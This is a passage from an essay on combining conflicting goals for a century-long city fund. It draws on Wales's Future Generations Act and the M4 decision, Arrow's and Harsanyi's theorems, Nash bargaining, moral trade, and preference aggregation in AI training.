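The best-known test of the Act is a planned motorway south of Newport, across the protected wetlands of the Gwent Levels. The inspector recommended building it after an inquiry that sat for 83 days. According to Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019), he found a "compelling case" for the road and thought that new habitat would leave the wetlands larger and in better condition in the medium term. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road in June 2019. Walker has since credited the Act with helping to stop it, as Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning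 to Welsh Government over M4 plans*.

The decision letter, Drakeford's *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport* (2019), gives little support to that claim. It gives two reasons for refusing the road, either of which would have been enough: the cabinet would not pay for it, and Drakeford gave more weight than the inspector did to the environmental damage. Its one short paragraph on the Act's duties says only that refusing the road would not breach them. The Act may have influenced the decision indirectly, since Drakeford also considered the government's well-being objectives, which the Act requires it to set. But the Act was already in force when the inspector concluded in favour of the road.

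The seven goals could not have settled whether to build the road, because they have no weights. The road threatened the goal of a resilient Wales, but the government's own assessment also expected it to bring moderate benefits to lone parents and deprived areas, which would count towards the goal of a more equal Wales.

Evidence about the Act's wider effects is mixed. The Auditor General for Wales found in 2025 that it was influencing longer-term planning and some daily decisions, but also that some bodies had given it little or no explicit thought and that it was not producing the system-wide change intended. Several witnesses told the committee that it is hard to prove which decisions the Act caused. Environmental groups said that nobody had successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision. Price's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* describes at least one small counterexample,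 in which a seaweed farm called Câr-y-Môr used the Act to win an appeal against a short-term licence.

Stokes and Smyth's *Hope-Bearing Legislation?* (2024) discusses the criticism that the Act is merely aspirational and nobody can enforce it in court. Smyth told the committee that judges might enforce some of the Act's duties, but that these govern how a body decides rather than what it decides. The committee wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges.

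Short mandates have also shaped how bodies carry out the Act. Local partnerships must write a new assessment and plan every five years, and the Vale of Glamorgan Council complained that preparing them takes up nearly half of each cycle. When the Auditor General asked the government to schedule an evaluation of the Act, the government put off the decision until after the May 2026 election, saying it could not commit its successors.

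Those successors reconsidered the road. In June 2026, Thomas reported in *Gridlock fears after minister takes M4 relief road ‘off the table’* that the new Plaid Cymru government had also rejected the old route, partly to protect the Levels. In October, the Welsh Government's *Plans for third Menai crossing and roads-based solution for M4 around Newport* announced an 18-month study of other road schemes. Two weeks later, the Senedd voted by 46 to 44 for work to begin on "an appropriate relief road". Groves reports in *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans* that the motion came from Labour, which had cancelled the road in 2019. Its leader, Ken Skates, said that the earlier scheme had cost too much at a time of terrible uncertainty. The Act's seven goals were the same in both years, so the budget and the election results would have been better predictors of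 Labour's position than the goals.

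## Combining goals by voting or by adding utilities

Like Wales's seven goals, the three groups' goals for the city fund have no weights. Each group clearly ranks consumption, wild nature and expansion into space, and the trustees need a rule to turn the three rankings into one decision.

### When majorities go in a circle

Voting on the uses two at a time is the obvious rule, but it produces a cycle if the groups are the same size. Consumption beats wild nature, wild nature beats expansion, and expansion beats consumption, as in the utilitarian trustee's parliament of theories. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The cycle would remain with groups of different sizes as long as each had less than half the votes, because any two could still outvote the third.

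If the trustees hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second, whoever sets the order decides the result. Expansion wins overall if the first vote is between consumption and wild nature, consumption wins if it is between wild nature and expansion, and wild nature wins if it is between expansion and consumption. A fund that obeyed every new majority for a century might buy a moor, sell it to raise living standards, cut living standards to pay for rockets, and then scrap the rockets to buy the moor back, with two thirds of the residents approving each step.

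### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. Instead of testing voting rules one by one, he listed conditions that a good rule might have to meet and asked which rules meet them all. These are the five conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents them, with one way of giving up each:

| Condition | What it requires | How to give it up |
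|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have | Vote only on questions where everyone's opinions fit on one scale |
| Social ordering | The result ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle | Vote on two options at a time and accept cycles |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers A to B, the result puts A above B | Use a fixed ranking, whatever people want |
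| No dictator | Nobody's preferences always prevail over everyone else's | Let the founder decide |
| Independence | The result for A and B depends only on how people rank A against B | Give points for each place in a ranking |

If there are more than two options, no rule meets all five.

A planner who follows one ethical theory's fixed ranking avoids Arrow's impossibility result by giving up weak Pareto. Arrow thought nobody could dispute that condition "except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". A utilitarian who worries about the hens would dispute it, since she would refuse the cheaper meat even if every resident wanted it.

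Slightly relaxing the demand for an ordering doesn't help much. Suppose the trustees require strict preferences to be consistent but allow A to tie with B and B with C while A still beats C. Allan Gibbard showed that one or more people would then each hold a veto. If all three groups hold one, they block every comparison between the uses of the fund.

Giving up the first condition works better, at least for some questions. If the residents were voting on how much of the fund to spend each year, some might favour 1 per cent, some 3 and some 5, and each would probably like a figure less the further it was from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favourite first. But the three uses of the fund don't fit on a scale like this, because each is some group's last choice, and the middle option on such a scale would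 be nobody's. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, recommends trying every possible order as an exercise. There is some evidence that discussion brings people's rankings closer to a single scale, so a citizens' panel might reduce the risk of a cycle even if it didn't produce agreement.

### Points, grades and lies

The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on a ballot, and it does not satisfy independence. If 40 households, 35 conservationists and 25 expansionists vote honestly, wild nature wins with 110 points, ahead of consumption with 105 and expansion with 85. Wild nature also won when the Borda count was applied to the theories.

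The households want consumption, so they might pretend to like wild nature less than they do. If ten of them put expansion second and wild nature last, wild nature falls to 100 points, expansion rises to 95 and consumption wins with 105. No one has changed how they rank consumption against wild nature, but the result for those two has reversed, which independence forbids. If all 40 households do this, expansion wins with 125 points, and they get the use they like least.

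According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, when critics pointed out that voters could cheat, Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people. Earlier advocates of the method wanted voters to swear an oath first. Other rules have the same weakness. In the 1970s, Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if three or more options can win, any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings either lets one voter always decide the winner or sometimes rewards a voter for lying. The trustees can make lying harder by keeping the likely totals secret. When opinions do fit on one scale, choosing the middle voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie.

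Another way around Arrow's theorem is to ask residents for grades, which can carry more information than rankings. If residents grade each use from "terrible" to "excellent" and the trustees choose the use with the highest median grade, this rule can meet versions of all five conditions. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework had left grades out. But the method depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by "good". If one resident calls any tolerable use "good" and another reserves the word for outstanding ones, the grades may be no more informative than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

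### An unplanned Borda count in AI training

AI developers have been using something like a Borda count without choosing to. To train a chatbot, they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a model that gives each answer a single score. The data used to fit the model include which answer won each comparison but not who judged it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the scores rank answers by Borda count, which is how often each answer beats the others on average.

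They imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families. Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants would gain 1 point from an answer about campus life, while the other 20 would gain 10 points from one about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The average gain is 2 points for the grant answer and 0.8 for the campus answer. But the campus answer wins 80 per cent of the comparisons, so training favours it. Like the households, the people who make the comparisons may have a reason to lie.

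Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a spread of scores for each answer. In a test on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, this method detected the conflict between the two aims. Avoiding answers with widely spread scores made the model much less likely to favour harmful answers that users had obtained by exploiting that conflict.

Later researchers have found further limits. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites a 2024 result like Arrow's about choosing an AI's aims through democratic representation, and an argument from the same group that a single system can't be fair to everyone with a stake in it. Some researchers would therefore let different groups set different aims for their AI systems. That could work for chatbots, but the city has only one fund. Libert and colleagues keep a version of the Pareto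 condition, under which an AI should not choose an option if everyone prefers another that every relevant authority permits. A system also has to behave consistently before it can follow any combined ranking. When Libert and colleagues gave nine leading models moral dilemmas, rewording a dilemma changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points.

### Adding the numbers

Rankings leave out how much an outcome matters to each person, which most people care about. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is starving, and the city could move some of Peter's money to Paul. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it. Now suppose Paul is the rich one and wants the money for another Bugatti. The two men's rankings are the same as before, so a rule that uses only rankings has to treat the two cases alike.

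Utilities contain more information, and the simplest way to combine them is to add them up:

| | L (consumption) | N (wild nature) | E (expansion into space) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three groups' scores | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| Sum with the expansionists' scores doubled | 16 | 16 | 24 |

Wild nature wins at first and expansion wins after the doubling, even though doubling a group's scores doesn't change the preferences they describe. Multiplying their scores by just 1.3 would change the winner, but adding 5 to each score would not, because it would raise every total by 5. So the trustees need to know whether one point on the expansionists' scale is worth as much as one point on the households' scale, but not how happy each group is overall.

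Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring each person's utility in numbers doesn't avoid an impossibility like Arrow's unless those numbers can be compared between people. Yet people seem to make such comparisons every day. For example, a parent who can afford only one pair of shoes buys them for the child with wet feet. A sceptic can say that the parent is judging who deserves help rather than measuring who gains more, but the trustees need some way to make that judgement too.

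The table lists common ways to set a scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, discuss the last four.

| Method | How it sets the scale | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | Everyone's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 10 | Someone with little at stake counts as much as someone whose life depends on the decision |
| Empathy | An observer imagines living each person's life with that person's tastes | Nobody can take on all of another person's traits, and observers may disagree |
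| Trade-offs between people | A benefit scores a tenth of a larger one if giving it to ten people is as good as giving the larger one to one person | It assumes that well-being adds up across people, which is the point in dispute |
| Trade-offs over time | A state of health scores a tenth if ten years in it are as good as one good year | It assumes that extra years never become less valuable as life gets longer |
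| Noticeable steps | Each smallest noticeable increase in pleasure counts as one unit | More sensitive people gain more from the same rise in income |
| Brain measurements | Pleasure is proportional to something like how fast certain neurons fire | The same change in the brain may matter more in some circumstances than in others |

The three groups' scores already have equal ranges, which stops any group from winning by claiming enormous stakes. But equal ranges also make the result depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes paving the moor for a racetrack. The conservationists think this so much worse than consumption that they are indifferent between consumption and a coin toss between wild nature and the racetrack. The racetrack now scores 0 on their scale, which raises consumption from 0 to 5 and expansion from 4 to 7. If the other groups put the racetrack somewhere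 in the middle, their scores stay the same. The totals are then 18 for consumption, 16 for wild nature and 17 for expansion, so the conservationists lose the moor because someone made a proposal they hated. (John Nash's solution to bargaining problems does without a common scale.)

### Harsanyi's theorem

Adding utilities may look like one rule among many. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that it follows from three conditions that seem modest:

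1. Each person's preferences meet the axioms for a utility function.
2. The planner's ranking meets the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner. If someone prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the planner prefers it too.

The planner must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

Here Uᵢ is person i's utility, each weight aᵢ is positive, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

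Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why with an example about sharing fruit, and the same reasoning works for public projects. Suppose Ana cares only whether the city builds a tram and Ben only whether it builds a swimming pool. The trustees can toss a coin in two ways:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Tram and pool | Neither |
| Second gamble | Tram only | Pool only |

Ana has an even chance of a tram in both gambles, and Ben has an even chance of a pool, so both are indifferent. By the third condition, the trustees must be indifferent too. Since their ranking also has to follow expected utility,

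½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(tram) + ½W(pool)

If building neither counts as 0, building both is worth exactly the value of the tram plus the value of the pool.

The weights come from cases that affect only one person. If Ana is indifferent between a bus lane and an even chance of a tram, and Ben is unaffected, the trustees must count the bus lane as half as good as the tram. So the trustees value what happens to Ana at her utility multiplied by a constant, which is her weight.

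The example also shows how the conditions rule out giving equality extra weight. Under the first gamble Ana and Ben always end up equal, and under the second one of them always loses out, so a trustee who cares about equality might prefer the first. Suppose the second gamble also came with a new bench that Ana and Ben would both enjoy. They would then both prefer the second gamble, but the trustee might still choose the first for the sake of equality. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post that applies the theorem to Yudkowsky's proposal, treats this conflict with their shared preference as a decisive objection to giving equality any extra weight. An egalitarian could reply that Ana and Ben each see only their own prospects, while the trustee can see that the second gamble is certain to leave one of them disappointed.

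Peter Diamond objected to the second condition in 1967. Suppose the city can afford only one project, and the trustees think the tram and the pool equally good. If they follow expected utility, tossing a coin is no better than building the tram. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gave both people a chance. Mongin and Pivato report in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that Harsanyi answered that planners should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, and Sen replied that the dispute was about what those standards are.

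These disputes matter to trustees who started from people's goals to avoid choosing an ethical theory, because they must take a moral position whether or not they accept Harsanyi's conditions. Accepting the conditions commits them to a rule that has the same additive form as utilitarianism and gives equality no extra weight of its own, while rejecting any of the conditions requires a moral reason.

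The theorem also doesn't settle the trustees' dispute, because it doesn't fix the weights. Wild nature wins if the weights are equal, expansion wins if the expansionists get double weight, and both charters meet all three conditions. To get equal weights on a common scale, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. That principle makes sense only if the trustees can already compare one person's well-being with another's. A commenter on the forum post pointed out a further assumption, that the people and their preferences are fixed. The space camps violate this assumption because they change which utilities the trustees will add up.

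### Do the numbers measure well-being?

Harsanyi believed that he had given utilitarianism a foundation. Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that his utilities come from choices between gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being. Suppose we could measure well-being directly, and each person's utility turned out to be its square root:

| | Well-being of two people | Total well-being | Total utility |
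|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 4 and 4 | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Second plan | 9 and 0 | 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

A utilitarian chooses the second plan, but someone who adds up utilities with equal weights chooses the first. The square root makes each person cautious, so they would rather have 4 for certain than toss a coin for 9 or 0. It also makes the sum favour whoever is worse off, as in the view philosophers call prioritarianism.

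The objection also matters for the fund. The households' 6 for wild nature partly reflects their caution. If they became bolder, and would trade wild nature for a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of consumption and a 70 per cent chance of expansion, they would score it at 3. The totals would then be 13 for consumption, 13 for wild nature and 14 for expansion. The households would still rank expansion last, but the trustees would choose it because the households had become more willing to gamble.

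In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi against Sen's objection, which assumes that there is already a fact about how much better one life is than another and that utilities might fail to match it. Greaves doubts that the word "well-being" was ever that precise. She compares the question to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a door twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Similarly, people could say which of two lives was better before decision theory existed, but "how much better" had no settled meaning, so Harsanyi was free to give it one. Greaves accepts the separate criticism that, even on this reading, Harsanyi established only a weighted sum.

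If Greaves is right, households who become bolder by definition gain less from wild nature than before, relative to the gap between their best and worst options. That sounds odd, but anyone who objects must have another measure of gain in mind, and Greaves can fairly ask what it is. One possibility is to ask the households directly whether moving from expansion to wild nature would be a bigger improvement than moving from wild nature to consumption. If their answers are consistent but don't match what their gambles imply, Sen can point to a real difference between the two measures. If they can't answer, Greaves's view looks more plausible.

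Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply to Sen more formally. They begin with an old-fashioned utilitarian who adds up well-being when there is no risk, and assume that her ranking can be extended to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical assumptions, they prove that her measure of each person's well-being must also be a utility function for that person, so any planner who meets the conditions is using a weighted sum of well-being. This result depends heavily on the assumption about gambles. In the square-root example no such extension exists, so someone who takes that example seriously can reject the assumption.

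### Agreeing for opposite reasons

So far everyone has used the same probabilities. When people disagree about the facts, even a unanimous vote can be a poor reason to go ahead.

Suppose two men are considering a duel. For each of them, winning is worth 1, losing is worth −5 and not fighting is worth 0. Each is 85 per cent sure that he will win, so each expects 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 from fighting. Both prefer to fight, so a planner who follows the Pareto condition would let them. But a man should fight only if his chance of winning is above five sixths, or about 83 per cent. They can't both have a chance that high, so they wouldn't both want to fight if they agreed on each man's chance of winning.

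Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. The two men agree only because they disagree about who is the better shot. Mongin also proved that such cases undermine Harsanyi's theorem. If two people differ both in what they want and in the probabilities they assign, and there is at least one pair of options that they rank the same way, no planner can follow expected utility and also respect every unanimous preference. (People who discount later benefits at different rates create a similar conflict.)

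Long-term plans are especially exposed to this problem because so few of their forecasts can be checked in time. Suppose the conservationists and the expansionists could split the fund now, which would be worth 6 to each. They could also leave it alone until 2126 and then give all of it to whichever group has more supporters, which would be worth 10 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Each group is 85 per cent sure that it will have more supporters, so each expects 8.5 from waiting and agrees to it. But waiting is better for a group only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent, which cannot be true of both.

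The trustees can test a plan like this by calculating everyone's expected result twice, once with the conservationists' forecast and once with the expansionists'. Under either forecast, one group's expected result is 8.5 and the other's is only 1.5, so the plan is a bet between the groups rather than an improvement for both. A marsh that one resident wants for flood protection and another wants for its birds could pass the test, because it could serve both purposes in the same future.

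One proposed repair is to respect unanimity only when people agree on the probability of each result. Mongin and Pivato show that this can fail too, with an example that can be adapted to two geologists looking for water. At first both think the water has a 49 per cent chance of being under the north field, 49 per cent under the south field and 2 per cent under the middle field. The first geologist then learns privately that it isn't under the south field, and the second that it isn't under the north field. Each is now 96 per cent sure that drilling in both the north and south fields will find water. They agree about the plan and its chances, but if they shared what they had learned, they would know that the water is under the middle field. Trustees should therefore ask people for their evidence as well as their probabilities.

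A planner could instead use the best available forecast and ask people only how good each result would be. Economists often defend this on the ground that evidence can show that a forecast is wrong, but nobody can show that a taste is. This is a good reason to consult hydrologists rather than voters about floods. But in a plan for a century, it is hard to separate the forecast from the result. For example, how good "a wild moor in 2126" would be depends on what happens in 2127, so anyone who scores it is also making a forecast. Some philosophers think that this problem has no solution, because one can always turn a result back into a gamble by describing it in more detail.

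### Which preferences to leave out

Suppose a rule keeping a despised minority of 10 people out of a new park would give each of 90 other residents 1 point of utility and cost each of the 10 people 8 points. The rule wins a vote by 90 to 10, and it also wins if the trustees add up utilities, since 90 is more than 80. Adding utilities would protect the minority if each of them lost more than 9 points. But the larger the hostile majority, the more each victim has to suffer before the total harm exceeds the total benefit.

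Requiring that nobody end up worse off than now can also protect cruelty. A commenter on the forum post described a kidnapper who gets much of his satisfaction from keeping a captive. Freeing the captive would make the kidnapper worse off, so the rule would forbid it. The rule would allow the captivity to continue, because that leaves the captive no worse off than now.

Harsanyi wanted to leave out preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and goodwill towards one person is no reason to help them hurt another. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more broadly to counting what people want for others as well as what they want for themselves. Leaving out all preferences about others would remove the residents' wish to exclude the minority, but also their wish for the people of 2126 to live well. That second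 wish is too important to leave out, because the fund pays out after all the current residents have died.

A narrower test is whether someone would still want a thing if nobody else lost by it. The conservationists score consumption at 0, but they would be delighted if the households could get rich without touching the moor, so they bear the households no malice. If the residents say they want the minority kept out because of noise, the trustees can offer them a quiet section of the park that is open to everyone. Noise was not the real reason for any residents who still want the minority kept out after that offer.

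The test doesn't settle every case. Someone who wants a murderer punished wants him to lose something, and someone who thinks billionaires are too rich, even when their wealth harms nobody, may want them to lose something too. Whether these wishes express malice or a sense of justice is a moral question, and the trustees can't answer it from the table of utilities.

Ill-informed preferences need a different remedy from malicious ones. Ruth doubted that the marsh would prevent floods. If she is wrong, the trustees can correct her forecast and still count her goal. Malice usually involves no such mistake. A man may know exactly what his neighbour will suffer and want it for that reason, so the trustees have to overrule him by a standard he doesn't share.

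That standard is a piece of ethical theory, and such standards can exclude preferences that should count. Many earlier generations' standards would have excluded the desires of gay men and women as depraved, though those desires required no one else to lose anything. Excluding only wishes for another person's loss would have prevented that mistake. A charter could also publish the list of excluded preferences and let later trustees change it, as long as they first heard from the people who would bear the loss.

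## Combining goals by bargaining and trade

If the trustees add up the three groups' scores, wild nature gets the whole fund, leaving nothing for the expansionists. Most people in the expansionists' position would rather negotiate. The fund can be divided, so the groups could put some of it into each use.

Suppose each group's utility is proportional to the shares. If half the fund goes to consumption and half to wild nature, the households get half of 10 plus half of 6, which is 8. With these scores, moving money between uses always hurts at least one group. No division of the whole fund is therefore a Pareto improvement on any other, so the groups need a further rule to choose one.

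### Multiplying the gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for choosing a deal between two parties. The chosen deal is the one with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails.

In Nash's example, Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The product of their gains is largest if Bill gives Jack everything except the box and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, they would gain 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. Tripling all of Jack's scores doesn't change his preferences. The product is then 180 if Jack gets the ball and 168 if Bill keeps it, so Nash's rule still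 gives it to Jack. But the total is now 27 if Jack gets the ball and 26 if Bill keeps it, so a planner who adds utilities would switch from leaving the ball with Bill to giving it to Jack.

Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

1. Efficiency: no other available deal is better for both parties.
2. Scale: the result doesn't depend on the zero and unit of anyone's utilities.
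3. Symmetry: if the parties' positions are mirror images, they gain equally.
4. Independence: if the parties would choose a deal from a long list, they would still choose it after someone crossed other deals off the list.

The proof starts by choosing units so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that total more than 2, because some gamble between that deal and the first one would have a product above 1. We can then add imaginary deals until the parties' positions are mirror images, without letting any total exceed 2. By efficiency and symmetry, the parties would choose a gain of 1 each, and by independence, they would still choose it after the imaginary deals were removed. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, proved that the efficiency condition can be replaced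 with the weaker-looking condition that each party gains from the deal.

As Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes, the conditions extend to any number of parties. Suppose that if the three groups fail to agree, the whole fund goes on legal fees, and each group finds this as bad as its own lowest-scoring use. The disagreement point is then zero for everyone. The table compares Nash's division with some others:

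| | Consumption | Wild nature | Expansion | Households' utility | Conservationists' utility | Expansionists' utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Nash, if no deal is worth 0 to everyone | 16% | 46% | 38% | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Nash, if no deal is worth 3 to the households | 40% | 39% | 21% | 6.4 | 4.7 | 3.3 |

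Wild nature gets the largest share in the third row partly because the households quite like it too. The product of the utilities in that row is about 114, compared with 108 for equal shares and zero if wild nature gets everything.

Doubling the expansionists' scores doubles the product for every division, so the shares stay the same. When the trustees added utilities, the same doubling moved the whole fund from wild nature to expansion. The conservationists also lost the moor under addition because of the proposal to pave it for a racetrack. Here, that proposal halves their gain from every deal, which halves every product, so the same deal still has the highest product.

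The independence condition is more controversial. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it and got a different rule, under which each party receives the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Extended to the three groups, this rule gives each a utility of 4.8, with 29 per cent of the fund for consumption, 32 per cent for wild nature and 39 per cent for expansion. Now suppose a new law limits wild nature to half of the fund. None of these divisions exceeds the limit, so Nash's doesn't change. But the conservationists' best possible result falls from 10 to 7, so the rival rule cuts the share for wild nature from 32 to 20 per cent. It is hard to see why a limit that nobody was going to reach should reduce their share so much. On the other hand, Nash's rule can leave a party with less after its options improve, which is what Kalai and Smorodinsky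 wanted to avoid.

Both rules need honest information. Nash assumes that each party knows the other's preferences and that both are equally skilled at bargaining. If the households pretend that wild nature is worth 3 to them instead of 6, Nash's rule raises the share for consumption from 16 to 34 per cent, and their true utility rises from 4.4 to 5.1. They would get the same 34 per cent without lying if they were more willing to gamble wild nature for a chance of consumption. Rasmusen also finds, in a different model, that a more cautious party gets a smaller share. A group's caution seems a poor reason to give it less of a public fund.

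### What happens if the talks fail

Suppose the households have friends on the council, and the council will give them a tax rebate if the talks fail. The rebate is worth 3 to the households and nothing to the other groups. Nash's rule now puts 40 per cent of the fund into consumption instead of 16, as the last row of the table shows. The conservationists and the expansionists both lose, although nobody has learned anything new about conservation or space expansion.

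Critics say that bargaining rewards power, and in this case it does. The usual defence is that powerful people will wreck a plan or walk away if it doesn't satisfy them. But the original division gave the households 4.4, which is already better than the rebate. The risk that they walk away justifies giving them at least 3, but not raising them to 6.4. The trustees could treat the rebate as a constraint, as they did with the port authority's veto, and keep the original division as long as it satisfies everyone's constraints.

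Nash described his solution as the amount of satisfaction each party should expect to get, where "should" could express either a prediction or a recommendation. The last row may correctly predict what tough negotiators will agree on, but recommending it to trustees who can decide how much power counts requires a further argument.

Powerful parties do sometimes leave a bargain. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with high or low endowments could solve a shared problem privately or together, much as a rich country can build its own flood defences instead of helping to limit climate change. People with high endowments consistently chose the private solution, and inequality increased. If the households' rebate were worth 5 instead of 3, they would no longer accept the original division, and the trustees would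 have to offer more.

Another response is to imagine bargaining from a fair starting point. *Altruism and normative bargaining* (2026), a commentary on a theory of moral psychology, suggests that explaining altruism may require more emphasis on bargaining under normative conditions than under actual ones. For the fund, a fair starting point might be a lottery in which each group has an equal chance of controlling all the money. If the talks failed, the groups would then expect 5.3, 4.7 and 4.3, the same as they get from equal shares. No deal would improve on that for all three, so they would have nothing to negotiate, and the division would follow entirely from the moral judgement that the lottery is fair. That is still a smaller judgement than ranking moors against rockets, and people who disagree about the ranking may accept it.

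### Trading across moral views

The groups may do better if they bargain over more than the fund. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer on farms, and she gives about $100 a year to fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor and eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they consider much more important. Ord calls this moral trade because it depends on the difference between their moral views.

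People on opposite sides of an issue can trade too. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to one for gun control. If the donations would cancel out, both would prefer that the $2,000 went to Oxfam. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side uses money twice as effectively. Each would then value the two donations together as much as $500 for their own campaign, so they should agree if they value a dollar for Oxfam more than 25 cents for their campaign.

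Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, points out that in moral trade, unlike in ordinary trade, each side would prefer that the other agreed with them. Someone who likes blueberries is glad that other people prefer raspberries, because that leaves more blueberries. Victoria would rather Paul agreed with her about animals, and she trades only because he doesn't. Pelc doesn't count it as moral trade when a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days, because neither minds what the other does on those days.

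Moral trade works best when each side cares little about the other's favourite issue. For example, a conservationist who wants to protect moors and is indifferent about space can easily trade support with someone who wants to expand into space and is indifferent about moors. Pelc argues that political polarisation makes such pairs rarer, since people who disagree about one issue increasingly disagree about the rest.

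People and organizations have tried such trades in practice. In 1987, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon in return. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. Before the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in safe and contested states who wanted to swap votes. For example, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a contested state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. A site called Repledge planned to cancel out donations to the two main parties before the 2012 election and send the money to charity, but it closed before any trades took place, presumably for legal reasons.

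Trust is the main practical obstacle. Paul might secretly eat bacon, so Ord suggests that each party could deposit money that it loses if it breaks the deal. It is harder to know whether Paul was about to give up meat anyway, in which case Victoria gains nothing from the deal, and no contract can settle that question. Ord thinks this problem is smallest among friends and in deals that last a year or less. It is much harder for a hundred-year fund, because nobody can say whether the expansionists of 2080 would have protected the moor without being paid.

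Pelc tested Americans' attitudes in two survey experiments with 4,300 people before the 2024 election. Large majorities were open to moral trades like Rebecca and Christopher's over both party politics and abortion, though more so over politics. People with stronger views were less willing. Credibility was the biggest practical worry, followed by discomfort with putting a price on beliefs. The researchers hoped to make the idea seem normal by mentioning that members of Congress trade votes, but this made people less willing. These were survey answers, and real markets for moral trade remain rare.

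Moral trade can also encourage bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that Victoria will pay him to stop. Ord replies that if offers made things worse overall, people would stop making them. That is reassuring only if they can see the overall effect. Victoria would notice that Paul had given up meat, but probably not that three strangers had started eating it.

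### A thousand times as much to share

In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could greatly increase what people can produce, and that this prospect would give rivals less reason to fight. He calls a future Paretotopian if nearly everyone would strongly prefer it to the present.

Suppose two parties hold half a unit of resources each, and the total is about to grow. They can share the new total equally, or one of them can try to take 90 per cent. If the attempt fails, both go back to half a unit. With a probability of success p and a utility function u, trying is better than sharing if

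p > [u(equal share) − u(0.5)] / [u(90 per cent) − u(0.5)]

If the total grows by half, the equal share is 0.75 and the larger one is 1.35. With logarithmic utility, the threshold is ln 1.5 / ln 2.7, or about 41 per cent. If the total grows a thousandfold, the shares are 500 and 900, and the threshold rises to ln 1,000 / ln 1,800, or about 92 per cent. The table adds the linear goal and the bounded goal x/(x + 1) from Hanna's case:

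| Value of resources | Success needed if the total grows by half | Success needed if it grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29% | 56% |
| Logarithmic | 41% | 92% |
| Bounded | 39% | 99.9% |

After the thousandfold growth, equal sharing gives someone with a logarithmic goal almost ten doublings, and taking 90 per cent would add less than one more. The losing side also has less to fear, because a successful grab would still leave it with 100, which is 200 times what it started with. After the smaller growth, a successful grab would cut its resources from 0.5 to 0.15.

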